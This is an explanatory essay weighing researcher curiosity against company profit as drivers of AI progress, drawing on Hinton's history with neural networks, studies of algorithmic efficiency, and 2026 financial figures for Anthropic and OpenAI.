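# Curiosity, Profit and the Pace of AI Progress: What Moves Researchers and What Moves Companies

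## The question and the distinctions it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved rapidly since about 2012, chiefly through neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers in universities and companies made this progress in many technical steps, and companies such as Google and OpenAI now pay for the expensive ones. People disagree about why progress continues. Some credit researchers who enjoy hard problems, while others credit companies that want revenue or fear what a rival will build. The answer matters to anyone hoping to speed the work up or slow it down. A tax on profits would do little to slow researchers who would carry on without them, and appealing to researchers' consciences would achieve little if their employers could replace them within a month.

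Geoffrey Hinton, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, distinguished the motives of company owners from those of researchers in Fortune in August 2025. “For the owners of the companies, what’s driving the research is short-term profits,” he said in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2025). He said researchers want to solve problems that make them curious and do not start from a shared question about the future of humanity. They have “little goals”, such as getting a computer to recognise things in images or generate convincing video. Fortune republished the article under the same title in March 2026, with both statements unchanged (Rogelberg, 2026).

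Both halves can be true because they concern different people. An owner who wants profit can hire a researcher who wants to solve puzzles, and neither has to adopt the other's motive as long as the puzzles are relevant enough to a product. Hinton has seen this arrangement from the inside. He sold his neural network company to Google and left Google ten years later, in 2023. He is therefore well placed to judge, but he gave Fortune an impression that wasn't based on a survey of researchers or a study of company accounts.

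"Short-term" is the weaker part of Hinton's claim. In November, Fortune (2025) reported his view that companies will have to replace human labour to make money on their huge investments in AI. Replacing labour on that scale is a long-term bet, and an owner who cared only about next year's profit would have little reason to make it. The more defensible version of the claim is that owners want profit, some of it years away. A company that loses money today for the sake of sales in ten years still has a commercial reason to do so.

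### Motive, payment and what would have happened anyway

Suppose an engineer works for a company that stores people's photographs. She likes the problem of getting a computer to tell a husky from a wolf, and spends her evenings on it, using the company's machines and pictures. After a few months, her program makes fewer mistakes than the old one.

She did the work because it was fun, which is an intrinsic motive, meaning one that comes from the work itself. The company paid for the machines because customers who can search their photographs by typing "dog" tend to keep their subscriptions. Nobody in the finance department has to enjoy the problem or even know that she does. The company also holds the control rights, the power to decide which problems she works on. It has let her follow her interest so far, but it could move her to advertising at any time.

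An organisation's reason for spending money can stay the same whatever its staff feel. Hinton made this point about Google in a Guardian interview of May 2023, which the German weekly der Freitag carried under the title *Geoffrey Hinton*. He said Google behaved as responsibly as anyone could expect under capitalism, but the law obliged it to maximise the benefit to its shareholders, which is different from the benefit to everyone. Lawyers would qualify that account of company law, but a firm full of curious and well-meaning people can still spend its money for commercial reasons.

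How much the engineer or the company mattered to progress depends on the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given person, motive or payment. Their reasons for acting don't settle this. If the engineer had found huskies dull, the company might have assigned a colleague to the job and had the same program three months later. Her enjoyment would then explain why she did the work but almost nothing about the pace of AI. If nobody else would have thought her trick worth trying, her enjoyment mattered a great deal. The same test applies to the company's money, which made little difference if a university would have lent her machines and pictures. But suppose the method worked only on thousands of processors. The money would then have been decisive, even though she never thought of it as a reason to do the work.

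McNicoll's *Geoffrey Hinton* repeats two remarks by Hinton, from the New York Times in 2023, that show how easy it is to confuse why people do research with whether it would happen without them. When asked in earlier years why he worked on a dangerous technology, Hinton used to paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the design of the first atomic bombs, as saying that people who come across something "technically sweet" go ahead with it. This describes a motive. Hinton also consoled himself with what he called the normal excuse, that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. This is a counterfactual claim about one person, and it assumes that other people found the problem sweet or that someone would have paid them to work on it. So the work could have gone ahead without Hinton but not without the motive he shared with his colleagues.

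### What a step is, and how steps add up

A neural network contains a very large set of adjustable numbers. To train it, a developer repeatedly feeds it examples, measures its errors and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the errors. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, take 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as the training compute of a notable language model in 2023.

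An incremental step improves the system somewhat and leaves most of it unchanged. The engineer might find a better training method, such as a better rule for how much to adjust the model's numbers each time. She might run the old method for longer on more machines, or remove blurred and mislabelled photographs from the data. The larger run uses more compute. The better method and the cleaner data let the model reach the same performance with less compute, and researchers call this saving algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the name is a bit of a misnomer, because much of the saving may come from data.

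The two kinds of gain combine in a quantity that Epoch AI defines as effective compute:

effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

If a new method halves the computation needed, a run of 10²² operations achieves what would have taken 2 × 10²² with the old method. If the company also triples the size of the run, effective compute rises sixfold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses more than 200 test results of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Growth in compute contributed even more to performance over those years. The rate of saving is very uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess for recent training is tenfold a year, within a range of twofold to fiftyfold.

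Three changes that each cut the compute needed by a third would together cut it to about 30 per cent if their savings multiplied, but in practice the savings overlap. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern language model, replaced its components with older versions one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same score. Most single changes saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an older design, but the measured gain from all of them together was 7.9-fold.

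A September 2026 test, described in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, shows something similar. It used small training runs to pair public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. Cleaner and better-chosen text gave a 12-fold saving over the period, and better methods gave 3.7-fold. Multiplied together, these would make about 44-fold, but the joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. The runs were tiny by commercial standards, and careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have room to absorb poor text along with the good.

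The steps are also very unequal. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, two changes account for 88 per cent of the efficiency gain at 2023 budgets, measured on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, to the Transformer, which relates all the words in a passage to each other at once. The other was a correction to how developers divided their compute between bigger models and more text. Unlike the other changes, these two have a benefit that depends on the size of the training run. On Epoch AI's reading of the same experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. The figures for 2023 budgets are extrapolations across about five orders of magnitude, so the 88 per cent deserves some caution.

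Even with that caution, the finding matters for Hinton's little goals. A curious person can invent a method on a small machine and have no way to learn that it is one of the few that matter, because the evidence appears only in a run that somebody else has to pay for. Hinton made a similar point about his field's early ideas in *AI Unpacked with Geoffrey Hinton*, an interview with the coaching company Valence. He recalled that the ideas worked well only with many connections, a lot of training data and a huge amount of compute, and that researchers “couldn't have done it back then”.

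All this concerns capability progress, meaning improvement in what AI systems can do, as measured by tests, by the length of task they complete or by how people use them. Commercial deployment is separate, and means offering a system to users who pay for it or whose attention advertisers pay for. The husky program became more capable when it made fewer mistakes, but the company deployed it commercially only when it released the feature to subscribers. It could instead have kept the program for sorting its own archive. Deployment can fund the next round of research, and deployed systems can lag far behind those the developer already runs in-house.

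### Motives other than money

Even if the engineer would have done the work without a bonus, she might have had any of several motives other than curiosity.

The economist Paula Stephan sorts scientists' incentives into puzzle, ribbon and gold. The puzzle is the pleasure of finding things out, a phrase she takes from the physicist Richard Feynman in her slides for a lecture in Mannheim. The ribbon is recognition from peers for being first to a discovery or best at something. Gold is money, in which she says scientists are “not uninterested”. She mostly discusses research outside business, but RIETI's *Economics of Science*, a summary of another of her talks, notes that some of the argument also applies to scientists in industry.

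The desire for recognition is easy to confuse with curiosity, since both make people work late without extra pay, but they lead to different choices. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) models scientists who weigh the possible rewards of a major discovery against what they would give up by setting other projects aside. Such a scientist cares how many competitors are working on the problem and whether one of them will publish first, while a purely curious scientist need not care as long as she doesn't yet know the answer. An employer who forbids publication removes the chance of recognition but leaves the problem as interesting as before.

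For AI, Stephan's scheme needs two additions, mission and habit. Some people work from a sense of mission because they think that advanced AI will cure diseases, or that it will arrive anyway and careful people should be the ones to build it. Such a researcher might leave a fascinating problem if she came to believe that solving it did harm. Others continue largely from habit. They trained for this work, they have another deadline coming up, and they have not asked themselves for years why they do it.

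Hinton's description of researchers fits curiosity, but it does not exclude other motives. Recognising objects in images was for years the subject of public contests with published rankings, so a researcher with that little goal may have wanted to understand vision, to come top, or both. Hinton's account of his own motive is clearer. He told the Guardian, in an interview that der Freitag carried, that he had spent fifty years building computer models that could learn, in order to understand how the brain learns. This is curiosity in the strict sense, directed at the brain, with the commercial technology as a by-product.

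### Three views, and evidence that could separate them

On the curiosity view, AI advances mainly because researchers want to solve interesting problems, and funding follows their discoveries. On the profit view, it advances mainly because companies expect to sell products, so they buy the machines and direct the researchers. On a third view, the main force is the belief that general AI, a system able to do most of the intellectual work people do, is within reach, combined with the fear that someone else will build it first. That fear produces a race, in which each developer moves faster than it would alone because it expects its rivals to move fast. The competitors are the frontier developers, the organisations that train some of the most capable models in existence.

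A very large training run fits all of these accounts. The staff who design it may be curious, the finance department may expect sales, and the chief executive may be watching a competitor. Motives are just as hard to infer from public positions. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, sided with President Trump against slowing frontier development. According to NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*, Trump argued that a slowdown would let China take over and that whoever wins the AI race wins the world. Hinton told the same broadcaster that Huang has a large financial interest in the matter because he wants to sell more chips.

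Testimony about other people's motives is weak evidence, even from someone as well placed as Hinton. He told the Guardian in another interview that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run Meta, xAI and OpenAI, understand the risks of AI and would "rather have the money". *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, in Tom's Guide, records that he then added, "That's my belief." He may be right, but he was guessing at their motives.

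Situations in which the motives conflict are more informative. A researcher who turns down a higher salary for the freedom to pick her own problems shows that she values that freedom at least as much as the extra pay. When managers move a team from a problem it likes to one that customers want, they show who holds the control rights, and the team's later output gives some idea of how much its enthusiasm had contributed. If the biggest gains appear only in training runs that no university could afford, curiosity cannot be sufficient, whoever had the idea. If capability improves as fast at a developer with nothing on sale as at one with millions of customers, current sales are not driving the improvement, although investors may be funding it in the hope of later sales.

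Pauses, resignations and funding cuts come closest to an experiment, since each removes one thing and leaves most others in place, but they are seldom clean experiments. When one company stops work, for example, its rivals usually continue, so its pause is mostly evidence of how replaceable that company was, and much weaker evidence of what would happen if they all stopped.

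## The case that curiosity drives progress

For about forty years, neural networks did little that anyone would pay for, and most experts considered them a dead end. A few people kept working on them anyway, with almost no commercial reward. Their methods now underlie nearly all advanced AI, so people who credit curiosity with AI progress usually cite this example first.

On this view, the hard part of progress is finding an idea worth trying, and people find such ideas when they pursue a problem for its own sake. Investors fund an idea once it visibly works, so their spending mostly shows which discoveries they noticed. Researchers with Hinton's "little goals" made those discoveries, which no investor could have ordered in advance. A stronger version of the view holds that these researchers would carry on, perhaps more slowly, even if every company lost interest.

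### Neural networks before they worked

Hinton became a graduate student in Edinburgh in 1972. In an interview the University of Edinburgh recorded in June 2024, he recalled that almost everybody there told him neural networks were a waste of time. They preferred symbolic AI, in which programmers write facts and rules and the program reasons from them. Their main argument came from a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert about networks with a single layer of adjustable connections.

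A small example shows the difficulty. Take a unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. The unit multiplies them by adjustable weights, w₁ and w₂, and switches on when the total is above a threshold t:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

Suppose the unit should switch on only when the two inputs are the same. When both are 0, the total is 0, so t must be negative. When both are 1, w₁ + w₂ must be above t. The unit must stay off when only one input is 1, so neither weight can be above t on its own. But then w₁ + w₂ is at most 2t, which is lower than t because t is negative, so no choice of weights works.

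A network with another layer between input and output can make this comparison. Minsky and Papert had no method for training such a network and, in Hinton's account, implied that nobody would find one, though they never proved it. Hinton said critics also assumed that deeper networks would get stuck in poor solutions, and for many years they didn't test this.

Hinton worked in poor conditions. About forty researchers shared a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, and his first network ran on it for hours. He doubts anybody understood his first talk to his research group, in 1973. His supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had recently given up on neural networks and kept trying to persuade Hinton to do the same. Hinton would promise to switch to symbolic AI if he had no success within six months, and then ask for another six.

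There was also little money in the work. Hinton lived on student and postdoctoral funding from universities and research councils, and later on a professor's salary. Academic jobs in AI became scarce in Britain after the Lighthill report of 1973, a review for the government's research council, harshly criticized the field. Hinton could recall only one faculty post in the subject, and a friend of his had to take a job in psychology. Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, writes that Hinton thought the project might succeed a century later, after his death. Someone who expects that is unlikely to be working for a fortune, or for fame he wouldn't live to enjoy. Google bought his start-up for $44 million, but about forty years after he began.

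The method that made deeper networks trainable became widely known in 1986, when Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published a paper on backpropagation. Once the network has processed an example, the program works backwards from the error E in its output, layer by layer, to find how much each connection contributed to it. For a weight w that affects a middle unit h, which in turn affects the output y, it multiplies three rates of change:

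∂E/∂w = ∂E/∂y × ∂y/∂h × ∂h/∂w

One backward pass shows which way to adjust every weight in the network, and it takes about as much computation as processing the example. Changing each weight separately to see the effect would take a million runs for a network with a million weights. Backpropagation finds pretty good solutions but doesn't guarantee the best one. Hinton thinks Minsky and Papert wanted a learning method with that guarantee.

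For two decades neural networks worked fairly well, but not well enough to win many people over. In 2009 two of Hinton's students, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, showed that a neural network was slightly better than established technology at the first stage of speech recognition, and by 2012 Google had put it into Android phones. Also in 2012, two other students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, worked with Hinton on AlexNet, a network trained by backpropagation to recognise what was in a photograph. They entered it in a public contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3 per cent of the test pictures, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

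*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) describes this as the widely acknowledged start of the shift to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Most machine-learning researchers had not expected it. They had known about deep networks for decades but thought them impractical to compute and theoretically inelegant. The winning method therefore came from people who had kept working on deep networks while they were unfashionable, which is the best evidence for the curiosity view.

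### "Technically sweet"

The phrase Hinton used to quote to explain his motive comes from a hearing in April 1954, when J. Robert Oppenheimer appeared before a board of the US Atomic Energy Commission. The commission had suspended his access to secret information before the hearing and revoked it afterward, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full*. On the second day, Oppenheimer explained why a committee he chaired had advised in 1949 against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, edited by Polenberg, 2002).

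Oppenheimer said the committee's members had objected to the hydrogen bomb itself and had not claimed that it was impossible to make. By early 1951 physicists had much better ideas for building it, chiefly from Edward Teller. He could not imagine the committee taking the same tone in 1949 if it had known about those ideas, because "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He added that people argue about what to do with it "only after you have had your technical success". He thought this had also happened with the atomic bomb, and recalled that the committee's later reports on the hydrogen bomb never returned to the moral questions.

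By Oppenheimer's account, the appeal of a solution had overcome objections that he and his colleagues already held, something stronger than enjoyment of one's work. His testimony on timing also supports the curiosity view. He said the date of the bomb depended on invention, and he did not think the country would have had it by 1954 without the good ideas of 1951. But he was defending himself against the charge that he had obstructed the weapon, so he had a reason to make his change of mind seem natural. He also warned the board that some of his colleagues would disagree.

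Hinton gave his own version of Oppenheimer's remark in 2015, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). He told Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Hinton did not name Oppenheimer; the magazine made the comparison. His later remark, which McNicoll took from the New York Times, repeats the first half of Oppenheimer's sentence exactly but omits the second, about leaving the argument until afterwards. The newspaper noted that Hinton had stopped saying this by 2023.

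Hinton was candid about his motive when he answered Bostrom, but he was working half-time for Google then, so his answer doesn't show what he would have done without the company. His years in Edinburgh are better evidence of that.

### How curious people produce steady gains

Hinton told the University of Edinburgh that he looks for problems he thinks everybody else is approaching the wrong way. Few researchers can choose problems this way. A doctoral student with three years of funding needs a problem that is hard enough to be interesting but can be finished in that time. In machine learning, shared benchmarks make such problems easy to find.

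*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a history and textbook of machine learning, describes how David Aha, then a graduate student, created a repository of datasets that anyone could download. Researchers train programs on one part of a dataset and test them on a part they held back, so they can rank the programs by their test results. The ImageNet competition, which ran from 2010 to 2017, did the same with pictures.

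In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the Stanford statistician Donoho (2023) argues that tests of this kind became far more powerful when researchers also shared their data and shared code that others could run unchanged. He calls the combination frictionless reproducibility. A researcher can download the leading program, rerun its experiment within minutes, change one component and post a new score. Others see the score, take the improved program and look for the next change. In Donoho's description, people exchange intellectual engagement, not money.

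He explains why a public challenge, shared data and shared code are all needed by removing one at a time. Without a public challenge, people with the same data and code have no agreed task to improve on. The $1 million Netflix contest of 2009 had a challenge and shared data, but entrants did not generally share code, so rivals could not build on each other's methods. In much medical research, patient records are private, so outsiders have no common data on which to compare results.

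When everything is in place, even a very small gain is worth having. If each change removes 2 per cent of the remaining errors, 35 changes will halve them. In practice it would take more changes because improvements overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found for savings in compute. Nobody has to plan the sequence, and each contributor can show that their change reduced errors.

Donoho has watched data-driven research for almost fifty years and describes the habit convincingly, but his evidence that it caused the rapid progress is weaker. The fields that adopted it also had cheap computing and heavy investment, and he doesn't separate their effects. One of his own examples suggests that contests alone are not enough. Researchers had held a public challenge to predict protein shapes for decades before machine learning brought a marked jump in performance. His account also implies that a developer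 that hides its code and data should fall behind, though a very large company might avoid this by sharing them among thousands of its own staff, who could run the same cycle in private.

In a 1957 essay on disputes over who made a discovery first, the sociologist Robert Merton offered an explanation for why people on fixed salaries hurry. He argued that scientists make their findings public and get recognition from their peers in return. That recognition goes to whoever was first, so even a scientist with no interest in money has a reason to finish before a rival does.

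As a student, Hinton proved that the training rule for single-layer networks also worked for units with more than two states. He was excited because this was going to be his first paper, but while looking for references to add, he found the proof in a book by Nils Nilsson. He could no longer publish the result as his own, but he had still had the pleasure of solving the problem, and he said it did him good to have reinvented it.

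Rivalry over credit can make a discovery happen much sooner. Suppose four teams are pursuing the same result, and each would take a year on average, with the same chance of success every month. The first success will come after three months on average. With three teams it will come after four, so losing one team delays the result by only a month. If only one team is working on a problem and it gives up, there may be no result at all.

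This makes the desire for recognition most useful on problems that many people already agree are worth solving, which are also the problems where each researcher is easiest to replace. Curiosity matters more on problems that others think are hopeless. Neural networks were seen as nearly hopeless in the 1970s, although even backpropagation had more than one inventor. Paul Werbos described the method in his 1974 doctoral thesis, and Yann LeCun published a version in 1985.

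Public scores can also make researchers less adventurous. The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson trace benchmarking, the practice of judging research by scores on shared tests, to the late 1980s, when funding for AI had collapsed and the American government steered the field towards measurable progress on tasks of military and commercial interest. They write, in a passage quoted by *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), that if researchers need a record score to publish somewhere prestigious, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". They partly blame such tests for the rapid decline of several alternatives to deep learning after about 2014, since researchers could reliably raise a deep network's score by making it larger.

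The history of benchmarks complicates the curiosity view, because a student who picks a solvable problem from a leaderboard may be doing it for her career, on a task that a government or company chose. Yet a benchmark also won acceptance for deep learning when it was unfashionable. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson, in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls a lot of stigma around deep learning and thinks the stigma might have lasted many more years without tests like ImageNet. Benchmarks gave researchers little reason to spend decades on a method that scored badly, but sceptics changed their minds when they saw a striking result on a test they understood.

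### Who paid for the curiosity

Hinton and his colleagues worked without commercial reward, but they had funding from governments and donors. Britain's Science Research Council paid for the Edinburgh centre, the only well-funded one in the country, and Hinton guesses that it wanted to keep up with the Americans. In the United States, the Navy had funded the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's single-layer networks in the 1950s. From 2004, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which draws on public money and donations, supported a programme on neural networks that Hinton led.

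British support for AI shrank after the Lighthill report, and researchers' interest in the problem could not replace it. Hinton says the report "pretty much destroyed" AI in Britain. His own work survived because someone at the University of California, San Diego, was willing to employ him.

Defenders of the curiosity view reply that these funders did not choose the idea that worked. This is largely right for the early decades. The research council paid for a centre where nearly everyone worked on symbolic AI. At Carnegie Mellon University, where Hinton went later, the leading figure, Allen Newell, did not believe in neural networks at all, but he thought it was good to have one person working on them in case they eventually worked. He and the university gave Hinton a salary and left him in control of his research. The reply is less convincing by 2004, when the Canadian institute knew exactly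 what it was backing.

Commercial money also contributed indirectly. AlexNet ran on graphics processors, chips that manufacturers had developed for video games. The New Yorker credits the leap after 2010 to these cheap processors and the growing supply of data, and says it involved no profound theoretical breakthrough. People who bought graphics cards for games didn't mean to fund vision research, but the profits from those sales paid to develop chips that no group of curious academics could have developed alone.

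Longuet-Higgins was at least as good an example of curiosity as his student Hinton, but people tell Hinton's story more often because he turned out to be right about neural networks. Longuet-Higgins had been a professor of chemistry at Cambridge in his early thirties, and at about forty he left an eminent career to study neural networks. His curiosity then led him away from them, because symbolic AI seemed the better approach.

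Suppose fifty researchers each devote their careers to an unpopular idea with a 2 per cent chance of success. On average one of them will succeed, and that person's memoirs will make stubbornness look wise, even though the other forty-nine were just as stubborn. The one success is a good argument for supporting all fifty, which is roughly how Newell reasoned, but it does not mean that any one of them is likely to succeed. Luck also helps to decide who lasts long enough to succeed. Hinton believes he survived as a graduate student only because his father and Longuet-Higgins were both Fellows of the Royal Society, and Longuet-Higgins would have found it embarrassing to get rid of him.

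Donoho goes further and questions whether the success of neural networks in particular mattered so much. He points to later work showing that a different design, which was easier to explain and needed far less computation, could have matched AlexNet's improvement in 2012. He argues that if somebody had entered it, the field might have spent the next decade improving that design instead. Contests had already brought several older techniques to human-level performance on tasks such as recognising fingerprints and voices. If he is right, Hinton's persistence helped to decide which method won but had much less effect on whether computers learned to recognise pictures.

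Donoho thinks other methods would have improved similarly given the investment that followed AlexNet, which included thousands of hires at very high salaries and billions of dollars each for payroll and computing. This is hard to test, since researchers found the alternative with hindsight and nobody entered it at the time. Whether or not he is right, his argument weakens the curiosity view. He wrote his essay partly to dispute the idea that big technology companies have a monopoly on AI research, yet he still gives their investment a large part in the decade after 2012.

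### Where ideas come from and when they pay off

The curiosity view is strongest when explaining where new ideas come from. In 1975 a manager with a sales target would have had no reason to pay for neural networks, and a funder who followed expert opinion would have turned them down. The research depended on people who were absorbed enough in the problem to ignore both sales targets and expert opinion, and on a few employers tolerant enough to let them. The same may be true of the next new idea, if it looks as unpromising now as Hinton's did then.

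The view explains the timing of progress much less well. Backpropagation was in print by 1986, and the people who believed in it were no less curious in 1990 than in 2012. By 2012, it was mainly the machines and the data that had changed. Rothman reports that Hinton did not anticipate how suddenly his networks would improve. Spending then rose enormously and progress sped up, but nobody has suggested that researchers became many times more curious.

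A defender of curiosity can answer that AlexNet's success drew many more curious people into the field, and that money merely let them try their ideas. Both claims are probably true. But the newcomers included thousands of well-paid company hires, and testing ideas became steadily more expensive. Researchers' curiosity can explain a good share of the methods. Ho and colleagues found, however, that growth in compute contributed even more to progress in language models, and someone other than the researchers had to decide that the compute was worth buying.

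## The case that profit and products drive progress

The people who decide to buy compute are mostly company executives, and they pay for it with money from customers and investors. On the profit view, this funding is the main reason AI keeps improving. A better model brings in money, which pays for the machines and staff that produce the next one. A company can replace researchers who lose interest, but if the money stops, it can't pay for the machines, however enthusiastic its researchers are. The view extends Hinton's claim about why owners pay for research to the pace of AI as a whole.

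### From one model to the next

Until recently, outsiders had to guess at the sums involved because the best-known specialist developers were private companies. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a prospectus, the document a company must file with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public.

The loop starts with a model that customers prefer. OpenAI's sales jumped after it released GPT-6 in September 2026. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a commentary hostile to OpenAI, cites a Wall Street Journal chart of business spending on the two companies. OpenAI's share rose from about 20 per cent in January to nearly 60 per cent in the weeks after the release, but fell back to the mid-30s within three months. Customers were much less keen on the follow-up, GPT-6.2. The Journal used data from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to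 many developers' models, so these customers could switch more easily than a bank with a long contract.

Based on figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 on running Claude for customers, and another 19 on marketing and on fees to the cloud companies that resell it. At least 36 cents went on computing for training, research and its own work with Claude. Staff and other costs came to slightly more than what was left, so the company made a small operating loss. Some of these amounts are estimates, since Anthropic doesn't publish the exact split.

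A year earlier, only 2 cents of each dollar of revenue remained after serving, fees and marketing, so investors had to pay for nearly all the research. The annual figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* show how quickly customers' payments came to cover a larger share of costs. The last column divides revenue by operating costs, calculated as revenue plus the operating loss.

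| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Share of costs covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million | 7% |
| 2024 | $386 million | $2,980 million | 11% |
| 2025 | $4,585 million | $8,060 million | 36% |
| First half of 2026 | $16,286 million | $693 million | 96% |

Anthropic's 2025 loss includes a $1.5 billion legal settlement. Without it, revenue would have covered 41 per cent of costs. Investors therefore paid for the company's early models, and customers did not come close to paying for the next one until 2026. At Anthropic, at least, the claim that sales drive AI progress describes only the recent past.

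Anthropic also says that customers have consistently wanted more computing than it could supply. A processor that it uses for research is then one that it can't use to serve someone who is ready to pay. The company nevertheless put about two-thirds of its computing into training, research and internal use. It gave up sales in order to have a better model later, which makes sense commercially if customers leave for whichever model is best. (It would also make sense to someone who cared about the research for its own sake, so the choice doesn't settle the motive.)

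Users give AI developers information as well as money. Suppose a programmer asks an AI system to fix a bug, finds that the suggested fix breaks something else, and writes her own. If her contract lets the developer keep a record of this, the developer can use it to help measure how often the system fails at similar tasks and to train the next model to prefer fixes like hers to the one she rejected. Many businesses forbid developers to train on their data, but their spending still shows which abilities they value.

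AI developers appear to respond to customer demand. Much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year with the company, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI spent a year outdoing each other with models for coding, finance and healthcare to win business customers and justify their valuations. Customers have influenced which abilities improve, but it is harder to tell from outside how much their feedback adds to the overall pace of progress.

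### Revenue, spending and losses

AI companies often announce their revenue as a run rate, which is typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, as the software developer Willison (2026) explains. A fast-growing company's run rate can therefore be far above what it has earned in any year. Anthropic put its run rate at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion in February 2026, over $30 billion in April and over $47 billion in May. These figures are unaudited. A prospectus is more reliable because an auditor must check its annual accounts, though usually not its half-year and quarterly figures. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion in its amended filing of 2 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is about $68 billion a year if the pace holds.

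OpenAI has not published a prospectus, and most of its figures come from leaks and unnamed sources. In late September 2026 press reports put its annualised revenue near $70 billion. On 8 October the Financial Times, citing documents OpenAI had shared with investors, put it near $50 billion. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*, attributes the difference to how revenue was counted, not to a collapse in sales. At the end of November annualised revenue was still about $50 billion, nearly 20 per cent below what OpenAI had expected for the quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Freedom Bunker.

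The two companies also count sales through cloud partners differently. When a customer spends a dollar on their models through a partner, OpenAI counts only its own share, roughly 20 cents, while Anthropic counts the whole dollar, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Comparing their revenue figures directly therefore makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI than it is, by an amount that depends on how much each sells this way.

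OpenAI's losses exceed Anthropic's by too much for accounting differences to explain. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to press reports on an investor presentation (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*, 2026). The Financial Times put the loss at $13.5 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). Neither figure comes from audited accounts. By either figure, revenue covered less than half of OpenAI's operating costs, which was roughly Anthropic's position in 2025. Anthropic lost $567 million in the same quarter, after making its first operating profit the quarter before.

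Cash burn is the cash a company spends minus the cash it takes in. Blake puts OpenAI's at $8.5 billion in 2025. The Information, citing unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's finances, reported on 1 December that the company expected to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, while its revenue tripled to $105 billion in 2027. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) carried the report. The Financial Times saw projections of about $278 billion in total burn from 2026 to 2030. All but the 2025 figure are forecasts, and a bad year for sales would increase the burn.

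Larger technology companies are also looking for outside money to pay for AI. Meta wants to raise up to $95 billion in its largest ever share sale, and SpaceX has agreed a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. The article also describes investors who increasingly doubt that the trillions spent on data centres and chips will pay off soon.

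### How a loss can be a bet on profit

OpenAI has no profits and expects to burn $45 billion in a year, which could suggest that it is pursuing a mission more than profit. Defenders of the profit view answer that investors pay for profits they expect, and for shares they think they can sell at a higher price.

Suppose a company spends $1 billion on training a model and starts selling it in the same year. After the cost of serving customers, sales bring in $300 million, so the company loses $700 million and its investors cover the loss. The model brings in $800 million in the second year and $400 million in the third, after which rivals have something better and the company withdraws it. The investors have put in $700 million and got back $1.2 billion. If they wanted a return of 15 per cent a year, the later payments were worth, in millions of dollars at the time they covered the loss:

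800 / 1.15 + 400 / 1.15² ≈ 696 + 302 = 998

So the run was worth about $300 million more to them than it cost, although it lost money in its first year.

Now suppose the company spends $3 billion in the second year on training a bigger model, which brings in $900 million before the year ends. The old model still earns $800 million, but the company as a whole loses $1.3 billion, nearly twice as much as the year before. Its losses can keep growing as long as each training run costs much more than the last, even if every run eventually makes a profit. Investors are taking a risk, because the second-year accounts would look much the same if the bigger model were about to fail.

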